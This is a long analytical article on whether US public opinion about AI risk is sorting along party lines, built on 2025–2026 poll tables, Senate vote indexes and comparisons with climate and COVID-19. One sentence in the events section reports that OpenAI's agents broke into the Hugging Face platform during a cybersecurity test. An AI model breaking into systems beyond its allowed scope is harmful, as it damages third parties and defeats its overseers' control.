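Asking similar samples the same question each time avoids most of these problems, but different poll series can still show different trends. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 54% of adults felt cautious about AI and 47% felt concerned in March 2025, and both figures were the same a year later. Over nearly the same period, Quinnipiac recorded an 11-point rise in the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. People who already felt concerned may have come to expect more harm, or one of the samples may have been unusual.

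### Where a gap has opened

The evidence for a new partisan gap is strongest on intense concern about AI and on the pace of its development. It is weak or absent on several questions about AI's dangers and the need for rules.

| Opinion | Most recent gap, Democrats minus Republicans | Has a gap opened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI | +1 (Pew, June 2025) | No, but a gap in the other direction closed |
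| AI is developing too quickly | +22 (AP-NORC, September 2026) | Probably, during 2026 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | +24 (YouGov, September 2026) | A gap exists, but its starting date is unknown |
| AI may end the human race | +4 (YouGov, spring 2026) | Yes between liberals and conservatives, unclear between parties |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | +7 (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | Only slightly, if at all |
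| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | +29 (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | It was almost as wide in April 2025 |
| AI should be more regulated | +6 (YouGov, spring 2026) | No clear sign |
| Keeping AI under human control is important | Small (AP-NORC, September 2026) | No |

The models only partly predicted the order in which these gaps appeared. Opinion on regulation divided early, as predicted, but some of that gap predates the party cues. Republicans seem to have moved more than expected on the pace of development, and liberals became more afraid of extinction even though Democrats said little about it in their advertising. By late September, the parties still did not clearly disagree about whether people should stay in control of AI.

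## Party cues compared with other explanations of the gap

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end the human race rose by 19 points, while the share of conservatives with that concern fell by 1 point. Party cues are only one possible cause. Over the same period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, several heads of AI companies grew closer to Trump, and AI systems became more capable and more disruptive.

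Any such pair of changes has a part that the two sides share and a part that separates them:

shared change = (change among Democrats + change among Republicans) ÷ 2

partisan change = (change among Democrats − change among Republicans) ÷ 2

When liberals are compared with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans, the shared change in fear of extinction is +9 points and the partisan change is +10. Conservative opinion may therefore be less stable than it looks. Something could have made everyone 9 points more worried while something else made liberals 10 points more worried and conservatives 10 points less, or perhaps nothing affected conservatives at all. The first explanation requires a late rise in concern, because YouGov's national figure was about the same in spring 2026 as in 2023.

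The table shows the same calculation for four other opinions. The first two come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which compares 2024 with February 2026. The others come from two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, in February–March and June–July 2026.

| Opinion | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans | Shared change | Partisan change |
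| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | +20 | −9 | +5.5 | +14.5 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | +6 | −7 | −0.5 | +6.5 |
| Oppose new data centers in my area | +12 | +15 | +13.5 | −1.5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +3 | +5 | +4 | −1 |

Bad news about AI should mostly produce shared changes. Opposing party cues or a new president should mostly produce partisan ones.

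### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

Trump's response to the proposed AI slowdown is a useful test of the cue explanation because it was prominent and has a definite date. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed the slowdown on September 12, 2026, to let safety research catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The next day, Trump said that people were worrying about "things that won't happen."

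Trump went further on September 14, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump's allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

Fewer Republicans should have said afterwards that AI was developing too fast if they followed this cue, and more Democrats should have said so if they reacted against it. A YouGov poll at the start of June found a 5-point partisan gap on this question. By late July, well before Trump's remarks, the gap had already reached 12 points, with 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The AP-NORC poll that Labow reports found a 22-point gap two weeks after the remarks.

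The polls differ in how they counted undecided people, which distorts the comparison. The three answers to YouGov's (2026) early May question about AI's pace added up to 100%, so that poll probably didn't offer "not sure." In the next two polls, more than a tenth of adults chose none of the three. The table therefore leaves out people without an opinion. Its July figures are based on the assumption that each party had the same share of undecided people as in June, about 8% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans.

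| Poll, 2026 | Democrats who said too fast | Republicans who said too fast | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| YouGov (2026), May 29–June 1 | 77% | 69% | +8 |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 74% | 59% | +15 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The Democratic share barely changed. The Republican share fell by 15 points after the start of June, and it had already fallen by 10 almost seven weeks before Trump rejected the slowdown. The margin of error on a change in one party's share between two of these polls is about 8 points, so the early fall is probably real. The remaining 5 points could be due to chance or a change of pollster. Trump may have moved a few more Republicans in September, but he can't have caused most of the decline, because it happened before he rejected the slowdown.

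The cause is unclear. Trump's main action on AI in those weeks was signing the June order on voluntary reviews, and Republicans who took their cue from it should have become more cautious.

Answers to YouGov's September question about whether AI's risks are very serious can't show whether party cues or something else explains the gap. Comparing them with earlier YouGov polls would be uncertain anyway, because The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed only registered voters that month, who may be more divided by party than the adult citizens in the July poll.

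Democrats seem to have been much more aware of Trump's position than Republicans were. In the *Trump and AI* poll of September 15–16, 63% of Democrats said he put innovation first and only 3% said safety. Correcting for guesses in the same way as for Republicans suggests that about 60% of Democrats knew his priority, compared with 14% of Republicans. Some Democrats may have assumed the worst of Trump without hearing what he said. Still, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI, and only 10% weren't sure.

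This fits the pattern in fear of extinction from AI. Most Republicans hadn't noticed a consistent message from their own party, so they had little reason to change their views, while Democrats could react against a president whose position they thought they knew.

Party cues can explain why conservative opinion held steady, but they probably explain less than half of the 19-point rise in fear of extinction among liberals. If 60% of liberals knew Trump's view, learning it would have to make them 32 points more likely to fear extinction to account for the whole rise. Even if every liberal knew it, the effect would have to be 19 points, and the largest effect Barber and Pope found for Trump's cues among Republicans was 16 points. On the middle estimate, repeating a cue every month could move a united party's voters by about 7 points.

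### Which party holds the presidency

People tend to worry less about a policy area when their own party holds the presidency, and more when the other party does. This in-power effect does not depend on messages about AI, since a voter only has to know who is president.

It is the best explanation for the change in confidence in regulators. Pew Research Center found that Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2026, while the national share who doubted the government rose only from 62% to 67%. Fox News likewise reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, almost the same share as in 2023. One would expect such stability if the parties mainly swapped positions.

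The timing also fits. Democrats were already 18 points more distrustful than Republicans when Pew asked a similar question in March 2025, about two months after Trump took office. He had signed a short order on AI by then, but few voters can have known much about his policy. Partisan views can change before an inauguration. Republicans became much more confident about the economy soon after Trump won the 2016 election, while Barack Obama was still president. A similar reaction could explain why the parties changed places in Jones's daily survey around December 2024, the month before Trump returned to office.

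People can judge even an unfamiliar policy by party. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done a worse job than Trump of regulating AI, including 56% who said much worse. Yet neither candidate had said much about regulating AI during the campaign.

However, in the same survey, 57% of Democrats said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI and 15% said the states should, compared with 47% and 15% of Republicans. Democrats who distrusted Trump's government still mostly wanted the federal government to lead, even though many of their own leaders were defending state laws. The in-power effect seems to change people's confidence in the current government more than their views on what governments should do.

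The effect alone also doesn't explain fear of extinction. If it did, conservatives would have become less worried under Trump, but they didn't. It could still account for the 10-point partisan change if something else made both sides 9 points more worried. It can't easily explain why Republican concern about AI's pace declined in the summer of 2026, since Trump had already been president for more than a year.

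The in-power effect is hard to separate from party cues because the president is the source of the most prominent cues. For example, a Republican who became less worried after hearing Trump's remark about a "SMART PRESIDENT" might have accepted his view of AI, or might have trusted him to deal with any danger.

Party cues and the in-power effect lead to different predictions about people who have never heard Trump's position on AI. The in-power effect should change their opinions as much as anyone's, but his cues can't. The predictions also differ when a president warns that AI is dangerous. His cues should make his supporters more worried, whereas the in-power effect should make them calmer.

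In 2023, President Biden's administration was already asking AI companies to make safety commitments, yet Pew found Democrats less concerned about AI than Republicans. That favors the in-power effect, although few Democrats may have noticed what the administration was doing. A clearer test would come if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and kept warning about AI. Without such a test, polls can show that the in-power effect shaped confidence in regulators, but not how much of the rise in liberals' fear it caused.

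### Opinions of AI companies and their owners

Democrats might also have become more worried because of who makes AI. If so, the partisan gap should be widest on questions about the companies, and it should vary with each company's relationship to Trump.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of well-known brands, supports both predictions. OpenAI's partisan gap grew from 1 point to 12 in two years, and Axios reports that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only 1 point, although its product is similar to OpenAI's. Earlier that year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, says every AI company in the survey except Anthropic had shifted to the right.

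If Democrats simply disliked AI, they should also have rated Anthropic lower than Republicans did, but they didn't. Their opinion of an AI company seems to depend partly on its politics. This comparison relies on a single company, though, and Axios doesn't report what Anthropic's partisan gap was earlier, so the gap may never have been larger. People may also know less about Anthropic than about OpenAI, and so have weaker opinions of it.

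Survey results differ on whether Republicans are warming to the industry. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. Republicans were still the most trusting group, but their trust fell more than that of Democrats or independents, so the gap narrowed that year. Pew Research Center, by contrast, found that Republican doubt about companies fell from 60% to 53% between 2024 and 2026.

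The Gallup and Pew findings can both be right. Republican trust may have risen after Trump's election and then declined, since Pew's comparison starts a year earlier. The questions also bring different companies to mind. Gallup's "businesses" could include a bank, an insurer or the respondent's own employer, while Pew asked about companies that develop AI as well as those that use it.

Some Republicans resent technology billionaires too. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which voters of both parties agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, the New York politician whom the industry campaigned against, and few people would choose the billionaires when the question is worded that way. Still, it suggests that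 Republicans can think better of OpenAI than Democrats do without wanting Altman to decide the future of AI.

Views of the companies explain much of the gap in their reputations, and probably why Democrats became more likely to say that the people leading AI don't represent their interests. The connection to extinction is weaker, because someone who dislikes Altman has a reason to expect him to keep the profits, but not necessarily to expect his technology to kill everyone. Even the strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which included Altman's photograph, lowered trust in chatbots by only about 4 points, far less than 19 points.

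This explanation also overlaps with party cues. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI because its CEO appeared with Trump is reacting to a signal from the other party, even if neither man said anything about AI risk.

### Events and experience

Frightening events should worry both parties, and conservatives had as much reason as liberals to be alarmed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Yet conservatives' concern about extinction was slightly lower that September than in 2023. The share of all adults who said AI was developing too fast hardly changed, at 65% in early June, 63% in late July and 64% in late September.

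Either the break-in worried few people, or something else reassured Republicans at about the same time. We would need polls that asked the same question just before and just after the news to tell which.

Liberals might also have become more worried because they heard more about AI. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. That 9-point difference is too small to matter much. Even if hearing that much about AI made people 30 percentage points more likely to fear extinction, which seems far too high, the difference would add less than 3 points to the gap.

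Differences in experience with AI predict a partisan gap opposite to the one observed. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in Gallup's panel of workers used AI frequently in their jobs in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more. Democrats use AI more at work mainly because they are more likely to have the degrees and jobs that involve it.

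People who use AI tend to think better of it. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of adults expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of people who had seen others use it but had never used it themselves. If experience at work drove opinion, Democrats should have been a little less worried than Republicans.

Democrats and Republicans use AI outside work at almost the same rates. In the June–July survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans hadn't used it in the past month, and similar shares of each party used it daily. Among all adults, 54% of those who hadn't used it expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. If each party's opinion depended only on how often its members used AI, the partisan gap on this question would be less than 1 point, but it was 5 points.

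Fear of losing work could still be separating the parties. Bloom and Makridis found no significant partisan difference in that fear through 2025 but a gap of 4.2 points by early 2026. They suggest that beliefs about AI may be starting to diverge more than people's jobs can explain. Other surveys from the same months found gaps of different sizes. In Annenberg's first survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Among people who were working, the figures were about 48% and 31%. But Quinnipiac found almost no partisan difference in March when it asked workers whether AI might make their jobs obsolete. Democrats may be more worried than Republicans about shorter hours but no more worried about losing their occupation altogether.

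Age is another possible explanation, since young adults lean Democratic and have become much more negative about AI. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports rising concern in this group, especially about jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI development than people aged 60 or older, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

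But there are too few young adults for this to explain a large gap. Suppose people under 30 make up 22% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans. If they became 20 points more negative and nobody else changed, the gap would grow by 20 × (0.22 − 0.15), or 1.4 points.

Events are a good explanation for changes the parties share, such as growing opposition to data centers. Neither events nor experience can explain more than a few points of a 20-point change in the gap between liberals and conservatives, unless the two sides reacted to the same news very differently. In that case, we would still need cues or the in-power effect to explain why their reactions differed.

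### What interviews with the same people show

A panel study could help to separate these explanations, because each predicts that different people will change their answers.

| Explanation | Who should change between interviews | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party cues | People who learn where party leaders stand on AI | After leaders speak |
| In-power effect | Supporters of both parties, in opposite directions | When the presidency changes hands |
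| Views of companies | People whose opinion of the companies changed first | After a company becomes associated with a party |
| Events | People in both parties who hear the news | After the event |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys form such a panel. The center interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19; 1,241 people took part both times. Trump was president throughout, so a change of power could not have caused a new partisan gap. The center reports the following results by party.

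| Answer | Democrats, first to second survey | Republicans, first to second survey | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppose new data centers in my area | 57% to 69% | 39% to 54% | +18 to +15 |
| Strongly oppose them | 37% to 54% | 24% to 36% | +13 to +18 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% to 80% | 53% to 58% | +24 to +22 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 45% to 41% | 38% to 36% | +7 to +5 |

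The margin of error on each change in the gap is around 8 points, so a small amount of sorting could have gone undetected, though a large amount would have shown up. Republicans turned against data centers at least as much as Democrats did, despite Trump's support for building them. The gap between the parties grew only in strong opposition, and that growth could easily be due to chance.

Among people interviewed twice, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points between interviews (95% confidence interval 9 to 16). The same people became no more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. This suggests that they were reacting to something specific to data centers, such as electricity bills or local construction plans, and had not turned against AI as a whole.

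Many individual answers changed even where the averages didn't. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's effect on the country and 0.55 on data centers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Party loyalty is usually much more stable over a few months, with a correlation of around 0.9, so when someone's party and opinion of AI conflict, the opinion is more likely to change. The instability also fits Zaller's idea that people answer from whatever comes to mind, and the possibility that some respondents answered carelessly.

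The size of the gap also depends on how Annenberg assigned people to parties. Annenberg counted 115 people in the first survey as independents in its May report and 162 in its August report. Although the interviews were the same, the partisan gap on AI's effect on the country was 12 points in the May report and 7 in the August one. With consistent party assignments, the gap fell by only 2 points between the first and second surveys, but comparing the May report with the second survey makes the fall look like 7.

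For now, the panel is evidence against strong party cues in the spring and early summer of 2026, before Democrats ran most of their advertisements about data centers and before Trump rejected a slowdown. It can't show which Democrats or Republicans changed their opinions, because Annenberg published individual changes only for the whole sample. A third round of interviews with the same people would cover Trump's September remarks. If interviewers also asked what people thought his position was, researchers could test whether opinions changed only among those who knew it, as they should have if party cues were the cause.

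## Signs that sorting is imminent, and where they stand

Repeated interviews with the same people can show sorting once it has started. Other signs, such as party-line votes in Congress, should appear before most voters have changed their minds. How much warning these signs give depends on how long voters take to divide after politicians do, which has varied from a few weeks to about a decade.

### How long earlier issues took

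In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits only for rich countries. In Gallup's polling that year, Democrats and Republicans differed by only about 4 points on whether the effects of global warming had begun. In December, President Clinton's negotiators agreed to such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, and Republican politicians attacked it. The split had begun within months of a unanimous vote, and by 2008 the gap in public opinion was more than 30 points.

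A narrower gap appeared much sooner. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after a public debate about climate change in the fall of 1997. National opinion hardly changed, but the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans had already diverged.

Merkley and Stecula tested whether politicians or voters moved first on climate. They combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and compared it with a computerized count of party cues in the news. According to Big Think, a rise in Democratic cues supporting climate science came before a rise in Republican skepticism, and changes in opinion didn't predict changes in the cues. An experiment with about 3,000 Americans also supported the idea that cues cause skepticism. If AI follows this pattern, how much Democrats say about it matters as much as whether Republicans agree among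 themselves.

COVID-19 divided voters within weeks. On February 28, 2020, President Trump called Democratic criticism of his response to the virus a "new hoax." In a Pew survey in mid-March, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the outbreak a major threat to the health of the population. By July the gap had grown from 26 points to 39.

Vaccine attitudes took longer to sort by party. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports that the partisan gap grew substantially during the 2010s. In 2019, Gallup found that 67% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought childhood vaccination extremely important. By 2024 the figures were 63% and 26%. The gap grew from 15 points to 37 because the Republican share halved.

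The experiment in *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, released in August 2026, helps explain how such a gap could build up. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly both to misinformation and to corrections from their own leaders, so the gap probably comes from years of hearing different leaders. But the president isn't always the leader who matters most. Republicans were slower than Democrats to take COVID-19 vaccines even though Trump had promoted their development.

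Opinion on genetically modified food stayed largely unsorted by party. In 2016, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans told Pew that it was worse for people's health than other food. The issue had much in common with AI, including public fear, heavy industry spending and a fight over federal preemption of state laws. That year Congress overrode Vermont's labeling law with a weaker national one. But members of both parties voted for the federal law and President Obama signed it, so voters never saw the parties take opposite sides.

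| Issue | When party leaders divided | Partisan gap among voters | Delay before a wide gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | From late 1997 | About 4 points in 1997, more than 30 in 2008 | About a decade |
| COVID-19 | February and March 2020 | 26 points in March 2020 | Weeks |
| Childhood vaccines | Gradually, then sharply during the pandemic | 15 points in 2019, 37 in 2024 | Several years |
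| Genetically modified food | They didn't | About 1 point in 2016 | No wide gap |

Opinion most likely sorted by party faster on the pandemic than on climate change because people heard from politicians about the virus every day, while climate change was rarely the main news. Exposure to AI is somewhere in between. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), an October poll, found that 83% of respondents were hearing news about AI, but 59% had heard little or nothing about Trump's order renaming it "Super Intelligence."

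### Eight signs to watch

The thresholds below are rough judgments, because four earlier issues are too few to estimate them from.

| Sign | Measure | Reading that would suggest sorting is near |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party-line votes | Difference between the parties' shares voting yes on bills about AI risk | More than 70 points on several bills |
| Agreement among leaders | Share of a party's prominent messages on one side | More than 90% in each party, on opposite sides |
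| Voters can place the parties | Share who name a party's position correctly, minus the share who get it backwards | More than 50 points among both parties' voters |
| Awareness | Partisan gap among the most aware, minus the gap among the least aware | More than 15 points and growing |
| Links to other issues | Correlation between opinions on AI and on older party disputes | Clearly higher than party loyalty alone would produce |
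| Salience | Share who put AI among the top two issues | More than 10% for several months |
| Primaries | How much worse dissenters do than similar loyal candidates | Several incumbents lose mainly over AI |
| Money | Share of AI groups' spending that helps one party | More than 80% |

A shift in the polls has to last before it is good evidence of sorting. Navigator Research found that Republicans' net favorability toward AI (the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one) rose from −1 in September 2026 to +15 in October. It had been +17 the previous December, so Republicans may have been recovering from a bad month of news rather than following Trump, even though the White House Accord came between the September and October polls.

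### Party-line votes on AI bills

Politicians divide before voters in both accounts of sorting, and votes in Congress are the best-documented evidence of what politicians do. In the 1920s, the political scientist Stuart Rice introduced a measure of how united a party is in a vote:

Rice index = difference between the party's yes and no votes ÷ total of its yes and no votes × 100

The index is 100 if the whole party votes the same way and 0 if it splits evenly. When the Senate removed the AI moratorium by 99 votes to 1, Republicans voted 52 to 1, which gives an index of (52 − 1) ÷ 53 × 100, or 96. The Democratic side voted 47 to 0, which gives 100.

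Each party was very united, and both took the same side. The Rice index doesn't measure whether the parties agree with each other, so the table adds the party difference, the percentage of Democrats voting yes minus the percentage of Republicans voting yes. The table counts the Senate's two independents as Democrats.

| Senate vote | Republicans, yes–no | Republican Rice index | Democrats, yes–no | Democratic Rice index | Party difference |
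| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the AI moratorium, July 1, 2025 | 52–1 | 96 | 47–0 | 100 | +2 |
| Pass the tax bill, July 1, 2025 | 50–3 | 89 | 0–47 | 100 | −94 |
| Advance the Ratepayer Protection Act, September 30, 2026 | 53–0 | 100 | 4–43 | 83 | −91 |
| Advance a broad energy bill, November 9, 2026 | 51–0 | 100 | 22–25 | 6 | −53 |

The vote on the tax bill, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025), shows why the last column is necessary. Republicans were less united on that bill than they had been on removing the moratorium a few hours earlier, but only the tax vote divided the parties.

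The figures for the two 2026 votes assume that no Republican voted no, which fits the totals. Both votes were on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have made state regulators consider requiring data centers to pay some of the cost of new power generation. The House passed it 417 to 3 (Santaliz, 2026, *House votes to curb AI data center costs*). Two weeks later, it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate (Associated Press, 2026, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes*).

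The sign of the −91 party difference is misleading, although its size suggests strong division. Someone who knew only the vote count could conclude that Republicans were the party of stricter rules, because they voted for the restriction on data centers and Democrats voted against it. But Democrats opposed the bill because they argued that it didn't go far enough (*Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, CBS News). They also dismissed it as political messaging just before the election (*Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*, National Journal, 2026).

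Six weeks later, after the election, Democrats split almost evenly on advancing the energy bill, which included a provision to make data centers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. The bill advanced 73 to 25. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists at least 21 Democrats among the opponents. Whatever the parties of the other four opponents and the two absent senators, the Democratic Rice index was at most 11. This vote is also weak evidence about AI, because the bill was mainly about speeding up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects.

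A party-line vote is also normal in the Senate. On December 3, 2026, all 51 Republicans who voted supported a motion on nominations, and all 36 Democrats and independents who voted opposed it, according to Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). One party-line vote on AI would therefore be much weaker evidence of imminent sorting than several in a row on bills that began with sponsors from both parties.

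This sign had not appeared on AI risk itself, though there was less evidence to go on because bills about dangerous AI rarely reached a vote of the whole chamber. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from the most advanced developers (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Senators from both parties were also negotiating a safety bill, but they disagreed about how far it should go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

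### Agreement within each party's leadership

In the divided-party formula, voters shift in proportion to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of their party's messages that take the party's more common side. In NOTUS's count of members of Congress, about four in five members with a clear view agreed with most of their party, so *p* is roughly 0.8 and 2*p* − 1 is about 0.6. If voters heard every member equally, each party's voters would move about 60% as far as they would under united leaders. In the middle case, that is about 2 points per party, or a 4-point increase in the partisan gap.

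Reporters who covered the same Congress described less agreement. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation but that lawmakers in both parties were "all over the map." Rothschild wrote that Democrats stressed the urgency of AI but had no common plan, and that the parties changed positions so often that voters had trouble knowing what either would do.

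In June, a panel of House Democrats, including Ted Lieu of California, was already choosing AI policies to pursue if the party won a majority. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. If the panel settles on a program and most Democratic leaders repeat it, *p* will rise quickly for Democrats.

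Republicans were becoming more divided, at least on data centers. Santaliz reports that Trump's enthusiasm for them put him at odds with Republicans who wanted to keep their distance before the midterms. Keeping their distance may have been a campaign tactic, and they could return to his side now that the election is over.

The parties' 2028 platforms will be more informative than the 2024 ones, which hardly mentioned AI. But activists and staff write platforms, and few voters read them, so a strong statement on AI would be better evidence of what the party's politicians are about to say than of what voters already think.

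### Whether voters can tell the parties apart

Voters can't adopt their party's position, or leave the party because of it, unless they know what it is. In the *Trump and AI* poll of September 2026, 55% of likely voters said that Trump put innovation first and 13% that he put safety first. The difference, 42 points, is a rough estimate of the share who really knew. It was 60 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, so Democratic voters have passed the 50-point threshold in the table of signs, but Republican voters are far below it.

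Polls on which party people trust with AI measure something similar, since a voter who sees no difference has little reason to choose.

| Poll, 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Neither, no difference or unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News, February 27–March 3 | 20% | 19% | 33% neither, 24% about the same |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 42% | 40% | About 18% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 21% | 23% | 39% neither |
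| Quinnipiac, late September | 29% | 42% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |
| Navigator, October 1–5 | 23% | 32% | 44% neither or unsure |

In the NBC News poll, fewer people chose either party on AI than on any other issue. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the poll, called the issue "up for grabs." Seven months later, Labow found much the same in the AP-NORC poll, where 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In Navigator's poll, 44% chose neither party or weren't sure on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. That share would have to fall by about 20 points for AI to look like an ordinary party issue.

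The two polls with the largest shares of respondents choosing a party gave different results. Republicans led by 2 points in the New York Times/Siena poll, while Democrats led by 13 points two weeks later in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Quinnipiac's sample probably wasn't unusually Democratic, because it showed smaller Democratic leads than the New York Times/Siena poll on the economy (6 points versus 7) and immigration (3 versus 7). The different wording may explain the discrepancy, or some voters may have turned to Democrats after Trump rejected a slowdown.

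Trust can also reflect general feelings about a party. Rothschild reports that Democrats led by 32 points on AI among voters under 30, while Republicans led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Young voters lean Democratic on most issues, so many of them may have chosen Democrats without knowing anything about either party's AI policy. A better test would ask people which party supports a specific proposal, such as outside audits or preemption.

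### A wider gap among the politically aware

Zaller's model predicts that the most politically aware voters will divide first, which makes awareness potentially the earliest sign in public opinion.

Research on climate opinion supports the prediction. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about global warming but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Conservatives disagree with scientists on both subjects, but only their climate doubts seem to come from politicians. If the partisan gap on AI is no wider among people who follow politics, party cues probably aren't causing it.

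No published poll reviewed for the earlier sections reports the partisan gap on AI risk by level of political awareness. Navigator comes closest, finding that 71% of active news consumers and 60% of passive ones were hearing negative stories about AI, but this measures exposure to bad news, not to party cues. A pollster could fill the gap cheaply by asking three or four factual questions, such as which party controls the House, and comparing people who answer all of them correctly with those who get most of them wrong.

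Education could distort the result. Micah Roberts, another pollster who worked on the NBC News survey, said negative feelings about AI declined as education rose. Politically aware people tend to have more education, so aware Republicans might be friendlier to AI than other Republicans without having heard any cue. The comparison would have to be between people with similar education.

### AI opinions that match opinions on other issues

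Once the parties divide over an issue, people's opinions on it should become easier to predict from their opinions on older disputes, such as taxes or climate policy. Political scientists call this "constraint". They usually measure it with a correlation, which is 0 if one opinion doesn't help predict the other and 1 if one predicts the other perfectly.

Party loyalty alone produces some correlation, so we need to know how much to expect. With two parties of equal size, a yes-or-no opinion has this correlation with party:

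correlation with party = partisan gap ÷ (2 × √(average share × (1 − average share)))

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The gap is 0.22 and the average is 0.65, so the correlation between party and this opinion is 0.23. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted stricter climate rules, the correlation between party and climate opinion would be 0.50. If party were the only thing connecting the two opinions, the correlation between them would be 0.23 × 0.50, or about 0.12. A measured correlation near 0.12 would therefore only confirm what the partisan gaps had already shown, while one of 0.3 would suggest that voters had begun to see AI and climate as parts of the same dispute.

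Published polls give only indirect evidence of whether sorting is imminent. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans disagree over the environment and foreign competition, which suggests that some AI policies have become part of existing party disputes, but that keeping AI under human control has not.

### Salience

Voters should sort faster on a prominent issue because they hear more cues about it. Salience should also affect how they sort, since Carsey and Layman found that people who cared a lot about an issue were more likely to change party over it.

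In The Argument's poll of registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, which Jain reports, 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but thinking that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people considered it a leading issue.

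Echelon Insights, a polling firm, asked a similar question several times. AI was one of the country's two biggest issues for 3% of voters in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 4% in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Each time, 45% or 46% of voters chose the cost of living. These polls came before September's warnings and the final months of the campaign, so more voters probably considered AI a top issue by the end of the year.

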